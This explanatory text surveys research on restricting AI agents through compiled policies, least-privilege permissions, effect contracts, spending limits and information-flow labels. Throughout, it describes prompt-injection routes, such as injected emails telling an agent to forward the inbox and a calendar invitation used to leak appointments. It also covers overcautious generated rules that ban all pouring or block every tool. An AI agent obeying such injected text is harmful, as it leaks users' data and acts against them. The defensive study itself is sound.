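A rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider its plan instead of asking the user. The rule is short because a separate function, "is_to_family_member", handles the difficult part, and someone has to program that function. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who often sends money to a son called Bob and might later have a friend or colleague with the same name. A function that checked only the first name would allow transfers to either Bob.

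Researchers tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs code, using 25 kinds of risky request with 30 examples of each. The agent produced code for 422 of the 750 requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 programs belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw the request described. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. They flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through timing. The researchers also acted as the user and inspected the 333 flagged programs, allowing 58 of them to run because they could do no harm.

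In a simulated household, hand-written rules stopped a robot from doing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto covered 96 of the dangerous scenarios. The checks took a few milliseconds, while a typical agent run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

Many rules also depend on what happened earlier. "Pay an invoice only after I have approved it" requires a record of the approval and which invoice it was for. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that keeps such a record as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, linked to the earlier events it depended on. When the agent proposes an action, a reference monitor follows the links backwards and applies the rules to everything that led to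 that action.

PCAS rules are written in a version of Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and if-then statements. Datalog can express chains of dependencies of any length. For example, if an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on a secret file, then the email depends on the file. Datalog is also limited enough that every check finishes, which matters because the agent has to wait for the result. An action goes ahead only if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it. PCAS therefore blocks any action that no rule covers, whereas a list of forbidden actions would let it through.

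Palumbo and colleagues evaluated PCAS on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. They chose six airline and retail tasks that each push the agent toward a particular violation, and ran three models on each task five times, for 90 trials per condition. The first condition put the policy in the model's prompt, and the second left it out and had PCAS enforce the rules. The pass rate rose from 48% (43 trials) with the prompt to 93% (84 trials) with PCAS. All six remaining failures came from GPT-5.2, which made mistakes such as leaving a passenger off a booking but didn't break the policy in any of them. The difference was greatest on a task in which customers ask to cancel a booking they made by accident. The airline doesn't accept that reason, and the customers rephrase it as a change of plans. With the policy only in the prompt, the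 models passed that task once in 15 attempts, and with PCAS they passed every time.

These results come from rules that fit their tasks well, and they don't show how hard such rules are to write. The researchers wrote the rules with help from Claude Code, reviewed them by hand, and knew which six tasks the rules had to handle. The cancellation rule compares the customer's reason with a list of unacceptable ones, so a helper function first has to extract that reason from the conversation. If the function extracts the wrong reason, the rule applies correct logic to false information.

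FORGE, a successor to PCAS, moves closer to working from plain English. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model translates the written policy into Datalog, people review the result, and further checks test whether the rules cover the original clauses and follow from them. The paper cites pass rates for FORGE of 58% without enforcement and 98% with it, again on six selected tasks with 90 trials per condition.

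### Rules for a single task

Policies that apply to everything an agent does work poorly for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another. An agent clearing out spam has to delete emails, but one that is only summarising the inbox shouldn't delete any. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose having a model write a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, then enforces that policy with ordinary code.

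The model that writes the policy receives the user's request, the documentation for the tools and some context that the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and file and folder names, but not the text of any email. An instruction injected into the text of an email can therefore mislead the agent but can't reach the model that writes the policy. This protection is imperfect because outsiders can sometimes choose a file name or an email address, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an address can be long enough to contain instructions.

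In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deletion and allows sending if Alice is the sender, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a reason in English, which here is that the recipient must be one of the work users on the email list. The code only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it accepts any address at the company, whether or not it's on the list, and would also accept one that ends in "@work.com.example.net", which could belong to anyone. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch mismatches between a rule and its stated reason.

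They tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, averaging over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a test with one planted email, in which an employee asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to do whatever the urgent emails asked. A test of one email with one wording shows that the idea can work, but gives little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

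That exception points to a limit of the approach. If a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in her manager's email, the right rules depend on what the email says, but the model that writes the rules isn't allowed to read it. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it could let an agent send the same harmless email a thousand times.

### A worked example

Suppose a user gives her agent this instruction: read all my email, write to my contacts freely, ask before writing to anyone else, never delete. The IronCurtain website uses a similar policy as its sample constitution. A direct translation gives four rules:

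| Instruction | Tool call | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all my email | Search or open a message | None | Allow |
| Write to my contacts freely | Send | Every recipient is a contact | Allow |
| Ask before writing to anyone else | Send | At least one recipient is not a contact | Ask |
| Never delete | Delete | None | Block |

The table applies the rule to every recipient, which the English left unclear. If the agent writes to a friend and copies in a stranger, it has to ask first. A compiler that checked only the "To" field would have let the agent send the message without asking.

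The rule's effect now depends on what counts as a contact. Some mail services save the address of everyone the user has ever written to, so her contacts may include a letting agent from six years ago. If the AI agent can edit the address book, it can add a stranger and then write to them without asking her. The address book is therefore part of the policy and needs the same protection from the AI agent as the rules themselves.

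Forwarding is a kind of sending, so the agent may forward anything to any contact. Together, "read all my email" and "write to my contacts freely" allow it to send a letter from the user's doctor to her landlord, though each sounds harmless alone. The rules check a message's recipient but not its contents. Automatic forwarding is a bigger gap. An agent that sets up a filter to copy all future mail to another address hasn't sent anything yet, and none of the four rules mentions filters.

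A mailing list has one address but many readers. If the user has saved the address of a parents' group at her child's school, the agent can write to all the parents without asking her, even if she knows only three of them. The enforcement point usually can't look up who is on the list.

Replies cause the opposite problem. If a plumber who isn't in the user's contacts writes to ask which day suits her, the agent has to interrupt her before it can answer "Thursday". She might want an exception for people who wrote first, but spammers also write first. The exception would also have to compare the sender's address with the reply address, because a sender can make them different.

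The instruction "never delete" seems to allow archiving, which removes a message from the inbox but keeps it. A user who treats her inbox as a to-do list could still miss a bill if the agent archives it. It is less clear whether the instruction allows moving a message to the bin, since many services empty the bin after about a month. IronCurtain's sample constitution rules out only permanent deletion, so it would let the agent put a message in the bin, where the mail service could later delete it permanently.

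A more careful set of rules would treat forwarding as a separate action that needs approval, count mailing-list addresses as strangers, lock the address book, let the agent archive messages but not move them to the bin, and ask the user about any tool call that no rule covers. These rules would also interrupt her more often, and some of them would be wrong for another user. Judged against Koch's seven parts, the instruction also fails to specify what record the agent should keep and who is responsible if a rule fails.

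### How 21 proposals get their rules

Michael and Roesner sorted the 21 permission systems in their survey by how users state a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules and how it enforces them. Six systems take natural language from the user and five offer fixed choices such as "always" or "never". Three use security labels, two use structured rules, and AgentSpec accepts arbitrary code. Another five give users no way to state a policy at all. The ways of getting from there to internal rules correspond closely to the three routes:

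| Where the internal rules come from | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts them from the request or other context | 7 | Conseca |
| A model compiles them from a policy the user has stated | 4 | IronCurtain, FORGE |
| The system uses the user's policy as it stands | 9 | AgentSpec, PCAS |
| Ordinary code translates the user's choices | 2 | MiniScope |
| The system has no internal rules | 1 | AirGapAgent |

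The numbers add up to 23 because one system, AC4A, works in three of these ways.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities. Twelve systems keep the effort for users low, eleven have a formal specification (one with a mathematical basis, such as a typed language or Datalog), and twelve enforce their rules deterministically. They conclude that no system has all three and that AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest. AC4A doesn't spell out its formal basis, and PRUDENTIA has to ask the user too often.

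FORGE may be an exception, since Michael and Roesner themselves list it under all three headings. Whether it is one depends on whose effort counts. FORGE's users can write in English, but if someone still has to review the Datalog, the work has moved to that reviewer. An airline with one policy and a compliance department can manage that review, but it is much less manageable for an individual with an email account.

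Rules also need to change as users discover what they left out. Only six of the 21 systems, including IronCurtain, clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later.

### Does compiling only move the error?

One objection to using a model to compile policies is that if the model can misread "never delete" while acting, it can also misread the phrase when translating it into code, and the code will then enforce the mistake. On this view, a compiled policy looks more rigorous but is no more reliable than the model that wrote it.

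Models do make such mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules in AgentSpec. The rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. When told to prevent a robot from pouring unsafely, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could not water plants. In driving scenarios, hand-written rules prevented every violation, while the model's rules did so in five cases out of eight. One of its speed limits for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

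Yu and colleagues counted the faults in rules that a model had extracted from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench. They found structural defects, meaning that a rule named real tools but could not work as intended, in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for retail (13%). One clause told the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools for authenticating customers. A more capable model made fewer of these errors but still produced a rule that would have refused every call to the airline's 14 tools.

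But mistakes are easier to deal with at this earlier stage. The compiler needs only the policy and a description of the tools, so it can work without reading anything an attacker has written. Its output also stays the same until someone changes it, so anyone who finds a mistake has to correct it only once.

In Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, much of the checking needs no model. Ordinary code found all the structural defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their fields. NOMOS can also replay finished rules against recordings of an agent working without those rules, and flag any rule that would have blocked a large share of the calls in successful runs. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the structural checks, but in the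 replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

With the surviving rules enforced, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline policy and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail policy. These figures cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring. On the airline tasks, the compiled rules did not do significantly worse than 16 hand-written rules, but the test was too small to show that the two sets are equally good.

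NOMOS still requires expert work. Someone has to prepare a vocabulary of conditions for each kind of business, and the structural checks can't verify that a condition means the same as the clause it stands for. Working rules can also be too strict or too loose. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, one compiled rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attack cases, whereas 46.5% of attacks succeeded without the rules. But the agent could no longer pay a new bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and in eight cases it sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

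The reply is therefore convincing for rules that can't work or that block nearly everything, but weaker for rules that work but don't do what the user wanted. Finding those rules requires knowing what the user wanted, and most users can't read Datalog to check for themselves. IronCurtain uses a verifier and a judge to check the rules, but both are language models and may make the same mistake as the compiler. Showing users some of the generated test cases would probably help, because "your agent is about to forward your doctor's letter to your landlord" is easier to judge than a rule about recipients.

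Early inspection helps least with policies written for a single task. A standing policy can be tested for days before anyone relies on it, but Conseca writes its rules while the user waits for the result of a request. Developers can have users approve each policy first, but then users have to read a set of rules before every task.

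## How can a system limit what the agent is able to do?

A rule protects the user only as far as the enforcement point can distinguish allowed actions from forbidden ones. If the enforcement point can detect only that the agent is requesting access to the calendar, it can allow or block access, but it can't apply a rule about Friday evening. Researchers have built systems that draw increasingly fine distinctions, from isolating whole tools to tracking an agent's total spending. Finer distinctions limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they require someone to specify more in advance.

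### One task and two sets of permissions

Suppose a user asks her agent to "book a table for four and put it in my calendar". She has chosen Friday 11 December and a booking website where she has an account. Agents usually connect to a calendar through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on someone's account without learning the password. The user approves one or more scopes, which are sets of operations that the calendar service defines in advance. Sharma and Grossman (2026) point out in *AC4A* that an agent asked only to create an event may end up with access to the whole calendar. On the booking website, an agent that works through the user's browser can do anything she can do while logged in.

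| | Ordinary account access | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar | Every event, past and future | Whether she is free that evening |
| Changing the calendar | Create, edit or delete any event and invite guests | Create one event on 11 December, without guests |
| Booking website | Make and cancel bookings, see past ones, pay deposits with a saved card | Search for tables and make one booking for four, without payment |
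| Damage if someone deceives the agent | It leaks or wipes her diary, cancels other bookings and charges her card | It books the wrong restaurant or time and puts a misleading entry in her calendar |

The narrower permissions limit what could have been a disaster to a booking she can cancel. OAuth scopes can't express most of the right-hand column. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as creating events, rather than the specific operation a task implies, such as creating one event with a particular date and guest list.

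### Keeping tools apart

The coarsest control is to isolate tools from each other. In a typical agent, the descriptions of all its apps and the data they return share one context, so one app can influence how the model uses another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-sharing app whose description tells the model to inflate a rival's fares whenever the user compares prices. Even without an attacker, the model might pass a travel app the medical details that a symptom checker collected, because both apps ask for "personal data".

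IsolateGPT gives each app its own isolated environment with its own instance of the language model. A trusted hub receives the user's request and passes it to the right app. Apps can't contact each other directly. To use another app, an app sends a request in a fixed format through the hub, and the user has to permit the exchange. For the restaurant task, the booking app would receive the request for a table for four on Friday, but wouldn't have access to the user's calendar.

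Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar system without isolation. IsolateGPT provided the same functionality on standard test requests, and the extra steps added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of them. It also protected against the attacks they tested, in which one app tried to steal another's data or change its behaviour. But isolation doesn't limit what an app does with its own account, so an isolated calendar app can still delete every event in the calendar.

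### Checking each call

The next step is to check every tool call and its arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they come with a way to list an agent's tools but don't authorise each call by default.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a rule language for such checks. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. Two rules for the calendar part of the restaurant task could look like this, slightly simplified:

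```
allow create_event when { date = "2026-12-11" }
forbid create_event when { not guests.length = 0 },
    fallback request user inspection
```

The first rule allows events on 11 December. The second refers any event with guests to the user. Conditions can also compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Rules that forbid take priority over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way.

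Like Conseca, Progent has a model write rules for each task, but it also lets the model revise them as the task goes on. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to her own Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading email, looking up her Slack name and posting messages. These widen the agent's powers, so someone has to approve them.
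3. The agent learns that her Slack name is "alice". The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies the change immediately because it only narrows the rules.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection also persuades the model to propose such a rule, that is another widening and needs approval.

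Progent treats a policy change as a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, and as an expansion otherwise. To check this, it uses a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, rather than a language model. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If no such call exists, the change is safe to apply. An attacker who controls what the agent reads therefore can't widen the agent's powers without someone's approval.

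The results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the author of the rules, depend on how Progent handles these changes:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never changed | 2.5% |
| Every change accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with every change accepted. The agents completed about as many normal tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

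The main results, 1.0% and 3.9%, show that a model usually writes sensible rules, even after reading hostile text. They don't test the guarantee about approval, because nobody refused an expansion in those runs. That guarantee matters more against an attacker who targets the model that writes the rules. It also depends on how carefully the user reviews each expansion. Only 6% of changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the user would rarely be asked to approve one. But in the Slack example, the legitimate request and the malicious one both arrived in emails, and a user who approves the first without much thought may do the same with the second.

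### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Progent needs a rule for each tool and its arguments. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish and calculates which ones a task requires. This calculation can be difficult. Google Calendar, for example, has 17 scopes for 37 operations, and 24 of the operations can be authorised in more than one way. Its scope names can also be misleading, since the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events but allows fewer operations.

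MiniScope first arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if the higher one allows everything the lower one does. The agent then submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make. For each scope v, the variable x(v) is 1 if the agent should have that scope and 0 if not. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope solves this integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

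```
minimise     Σ cost(v) · x(v)    over all scopes v
subject to   Σ x(v) ≥ 1          for each call i in the plan,
                                 over the scopes v that cover call i
             x(v) = 0 or 1       for each scope v
```

MiniScope looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight in which at least one scope covers each planned call. A scope covers a call if the service accepts that scope, or one below it in the hierarchy, for the call. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope fixes their variables at 1 and finds the addition with the lowest total weight.

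Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a different result from the solver, which minimizes the total number of operations allowed by the chosen scopes. Suppose scope A covers the first of two calls, scope B covers the second, and each allows five operations. Scope C covers both calls and allows eight. Choosing call by call gives A and B, for a total of ten, while the solver chooses C, for a total of eight. But C may not grant the least privilege. If A and B share three operations, they allow only seven different operations between them, but the solver's total counts the shared ones twice.

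The cost also treats every operation as equally dangerous, so reading a time zone counts as much as deleting a calendar. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure. Some measure is needed to choose between sets of permissions, because there may be no single smallest set that is sufficient for the task. One sufficient set might let the agent read everything, while another lets it edit one calendar, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether its solution is unique.

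MiniScope was tested on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, with requests generated by a language model. When language models chose the scopes instead of the solver, commercial models matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%, as judged by MiniScope's own cost measure. On tasks that spanned several services, the weakest model's choices allowed an average of 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

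Zhu and colleagues used the same calculation to find six cases of excessive permissions across ChatGPT and Claude. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Google Calendar connection requested scopes that allowed 12 operations when its tools needed 5, and its Gmail connection requested scopes that allowed 50 when its tools needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails and events, although the product described both connections as read-only.

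When a plan needs a new scope, MiniScope asks the user for permission. The user can allow the scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. If an instruction injected into an email tells the agent to delete messages when the user only wanted a reply, the user sees an unexpected request for permission to delete. But once the user grants a scope, MiniScope doesn't check how the agent uses it, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

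### Permissions on things instead of tools

Sharma and Grossman attach permissions to the things an agent acts on, such as a day in the calendar or one flight. In their system, AC4A, each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar might have years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in this tree with an action, so the permission to add the restaurant booking would be:

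```
Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(11), create
```

When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts everything the user has granted for that action, and allows the call only if nothing is left. If an agent needs to read June and July but has permission only for June, July is left over, so AC4A blocks the call. It can also show the user which permission is missing.

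AC4A can apply the same permissions in a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent lacks permission for. An agent that may read the calendar but not add to it would see the events and a blank box over the "New event" button. Parts left out of the file stay visible, so the agent can still use a button that someone forgot to list.

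Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that uses Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed only to read June 2026 in the calendar could not read July or add an event on 29 June. In the browser version, booking one flight required four permissions: to read June, view flights, book that flight and read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered many of the forbidden requests by hand and measured no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the design works but not how often it would interfere with normal use.

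AC4A's permissions last until the user removes them. If she lets the agent change an event on a certain day, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. *CreepScope* (2026) treats correct authorisation of each call and least privilege over time as separate properties. A system can have the first and still violate the second, because a permission can remain in place after the task it was granted for has ended.

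### Recovering actions from clicks

Browser agents pose another problem because their tools are clicks and keystrokes. A rule against clicking a certain point on the screen is of little use, since what is there depends on the page and the window size. Blocking individual steps works no better. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but it reached the site through a search engine.

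ceLLMate is a browser extension that intercepts the requests a browser sends to a website's server. Almost anything a click does to a user's account requires such a request, and these requests have stable meanings. For example, placing an order on Amazon always sends the same type of request to the same address, whichever button or shortcut leads there. ceLLMate looks up each request in an "agent sitemap", a list that translates requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The website's developers, or a third party they trust, would write this list along with a set of ready-made rules for the actions.

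For each task, ceLLMate uses a language model to predict which rules the task needs and fill in details such as a price limit. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, so a hostile web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and ordinary code enforces it. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so to enforce a price limit, ceLLMate has to read the total from the checkout page beforehand and make sure it is still current when the agent places the order.

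Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models chose exactly the right rules in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of task. In the 32 shopping tasks that also needed details such as a price, they got both the rules and the details right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. Another allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it, although the user had asked for both.

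ceLLMate was tested on GitLab, a site for software projects, using scripts that behaved like an agent under an attacker's complete control and tried to reach 12 goals. The rules allowed only what was needed to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, each of which required an action outside the rules, such as deleting a project. An attacker who only wanted to post a harmful comment would have succeeded. Page loading took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300. ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, a type of continuous connection that many sites use for live updates.

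### When permitted calls add up to something forbidden

Suppose the agent in the restaurant task is allowed to read the calendar and create events. An attacker plants an instruction on the booking site telling the agent to create an event, copy the user's appointments for the month into its description and invite an outside address. Many calendar services email an invitation to each guest, so the attacker receives the appointments. The agent has done this with only permitted tools, without using the "send email" tool.

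A rule against guests blocks this route, but the booking form probably has a box for special requests, where the agent could put the appointments. Code can easily check the number of guests, but it can't easily check whether a sentence about allergies also reveals a medical appointment. Letting the agent see only when the user is free helps more, because the agent then has fewer details to leak.

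Another approach is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes this for company agents, in addition to limits based on the employee's role and the task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how permissions can combine across several agents, none of which has a dangerous set by itself. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, before counting groups of three or the different arguments each tool accepts. Labels that follow the data from one call to the next can cover many of these cases with a single rule.

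The calendar invitation also shows that one call can have several effects. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes writing permissions in terms of effects instead of tools. An effect is a consequence the user cares about, such as reading a file, telling someone something or spending money. Before the task starts, the user or a service acting for her issues a grant that lists the effects the task may have and conditions such as an expiry time. For the restaurant booking, the grant would list the three effects in the right-hand column of the first table.

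Each tool comes with an effect contract, a signed statement of everything a given call might do. If c is a call, κ(c) the effects in its contract and C the effects in the grant, the enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C. Creating an event without guests passes. Creating one with a guest has the additional effect of disclosing the event to that person, which isn't in the grant, so the enforcement point blocks it. The complete test has four parts:

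- The effects of the agent's whole plan fit within the grant.
- The effects of each call fit within it too, checked again just before the call in case the plan or tool has changed.
- Any conditions are met, such as a required approval, and the data involved may go where the call would send it.
- Enough of the budget remains, and the system can reserve it.

The check on the whole plan addresses a weakness in the usual idea of least privilege, which minimizes the permissions for a given plan without considering whether another plan would need fewer. For example, an agent could find a free evening by looking at the calendar on the user's device or by sending the calendar to an outside scheduling service. Even the smallest permissions for the second plan would be excessive, because the first plan doesn't disclose anything. Wei and Xiong would have the agent look for a plan that fits the permissions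 it already has before it asks for more.

Wei and Xiong prove that text the agent reads can influence which permitted effects occur but can't add new ones. The proof assumes that the contracts are true. If the calendar service's contract omits that the service emails guests, the check passes and the invitation goes out. If the contract lists email as a possible effect of creating any event, with or without guests, the enforcement point blocks every event and the agent can't finish the task. Wei and Xiong specify the design but haven't measured it in use. They compared 55 existing systems with it and found none that covers all of grants, plans, delegation, data flows and running totals.

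### Spending and rate limits

Limits on money and quantity are among the easiest rules to enforce, because code needs only a number from the call and a running total. But a limit on each purchase isn't enough, as Meng and colleagues point out, because an agent allowed to check out carts under $50 could buy two carts at $49 each. ceLLMate can therefore count an agent's orders and stop it after the first. A limit on messages per hour works the same way and would stop the repeated emails that Conseca lets through.

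Simultaneous actions can still push a total over its limit. Suppose $60 remains in a budget and two sub-agents each want to spend $40. If both check the balance before either pays, both see enough money and they spend $80. In Wei and Xiong's design, checking the balance and reserving the money are a single step that nothing can interrupt. The first sub-agent reserves $40, and the second finds only $20 left. The money reserved plus the money spent never exceeds the budget.

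The system also uses this record to handle retries. If a payment times out, the agent may not know whether it went through. Each purchase has an identifier that stays the same when the agent tries again, so the shop can recognise the repeat and charge only once. Until the outcome is clear, the system counts the money as spent. It also needs an overall spending limit on top of the budget for each task, because an attacker who can split a purchase into ten tasks could otherwise spend ten budgets on it.

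Spending limits depend on checking the right amount. A restaurant may take card details without charging anything, then collect a fee if nobody turns up. The amount paid at booking is zero, so a check on that amount would miss the fee. AC4A can't directly express a rule such as "under $200", although Sharma and Grossman plan to add such comparisons.

### What the limits cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a least-privilege system by more than the attacks it prevents. The other measures include how often it wrongly blocks a call, how much work it makes for users and how much it slows the agent down. The published delays are small compared with the time a language model takes. Wrongly blocked tasks and the work of describing each service are harder to dismiss:

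| System | What someone has to write and keep up to date |
|---|---|
| Progent | General rules, if wanted; a model writes the rest for each task |
| MiniScope | A list of which scopes each operation accepts, taken from the service's documentation |
| AC4A | A resource tree and functions for each application, and a configuration file for each website |
| ceLLMate | A sitemap and a set of rules for each website |
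| Wei and Xiong's design | A signed effect contract for each version of each service |

Sharma and Grossman call this upkeep the biggest practical limitation of AC4A. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. An outdated configuration might block something the user needs or reveal something she meant to hide. For ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues described 51 GitLab operations by hand. They expect websites to take over this work to protect their users, but a site that would rather keep agents out has little reason to do so. MiniScope requires the least new work because it relies on scopes that services already publish, but it can't be more precise than those scopes.

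Vague requests are another difficulty. ceLLMate rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't specify which website the agent may use. It would also reject the user's original request, "book a table for four and put it in my calendar". Refusing is safe, but people use agents partly to avoid working out such details themselves. Progent, MiniScope and AC4A can instead start with few permissions and request more when needed.

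If the user hasn't chosen an evening, the agent has to look for one before anybody can write a rule about 11 December. It could begin with permission to see when she is free over the next month, without the details of her appointments, and lose that permission once she picks a date. Progent would remove the permission without asking her, since doing so only narrows the rules. She can wait to grant permission to book until the agent has found a restaurant and a time, so that she approves one particular booking. A request such as "sort out my trip to Lisbon" is harder to split into stages, because each booking changes what the agent has to look up next. The user then has to either answer more questions or grant more permissions than the task turns out to need.

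## How can a system control where the user's data goes?

In the restaurant booking, an attacker could extract the user's appointments through a calendar invitation even though the agent used only permitted tools. A rule about a single call can miss this because it doesn't record where the text in the event's description came from. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling data by source or sensitivity, carrying the labels over to anything derived from the data, and checking them before the agent acts. The same labels can implement two of the ten principles, confidentiality and taking instructions only from the user.

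### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice orders labels by how restrictive they are, and any two labels have a join (⊔), the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

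| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | Trusted (T) or untrusted (U) | Any set of permitted readers |
| Label of combined data | Untrusted if any source is untrusted | Only people who may read every source |
| Example | T ⊔ U = U | {Ana, Ben, Cal} ⊔ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal} |

Joins can only make labels stricter, so a practical system also needs a way to relax them. Declassification is an authorised decision to release data despite the restrictions in its label. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which someone vouches for untrusted data. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), researchers classify declassification rules by what they release, who may release it, where in the system this happens and when. The system it describes ties each release to one exact text and one recipient, so the agent can't reuse the user's approval for a different message.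 The system can't control what the recipient does afterwards.

### Two checks before a tool call

Suppose an agent proposes a tool call with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to make the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels on the arguments. Costa and colleagues define two checks:

```
Trusted action:   integrity(ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = T
Permitted flow:   recipients ⊆ readers(d),  where d is the data sent
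```

The trusted-action check prevents untrusted data from deciding a consequential action, such as a payment. A looser version applies only to the decision and to certain arguments, so an agent could send a summary of an untrusted web page as long as the user chose the recipient. The permitted-flow check prevents data from reaching anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow check limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An attacker might still get the agent to send a colleague an embarrassing message, provided the colleague is allowed to read everything in it. The trusted-action check alone would let the agent send data to someone outside the list of readers, but only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification. For example, if a user tells her agent to send her lease to a new accountant, the system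 can assume that she means to share it. Requiring both checks gives the strongest protection but blocks more legitimate work than either check alone.

### One model plans and another reads

Once an ordinary agent has read an email from a stranger, every later decision it makes in that conversation is untrusted, so the trusted-action check blocks any further consequential actions.

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but can't make tool calls. An injected instruction may still manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can only return a bad value.

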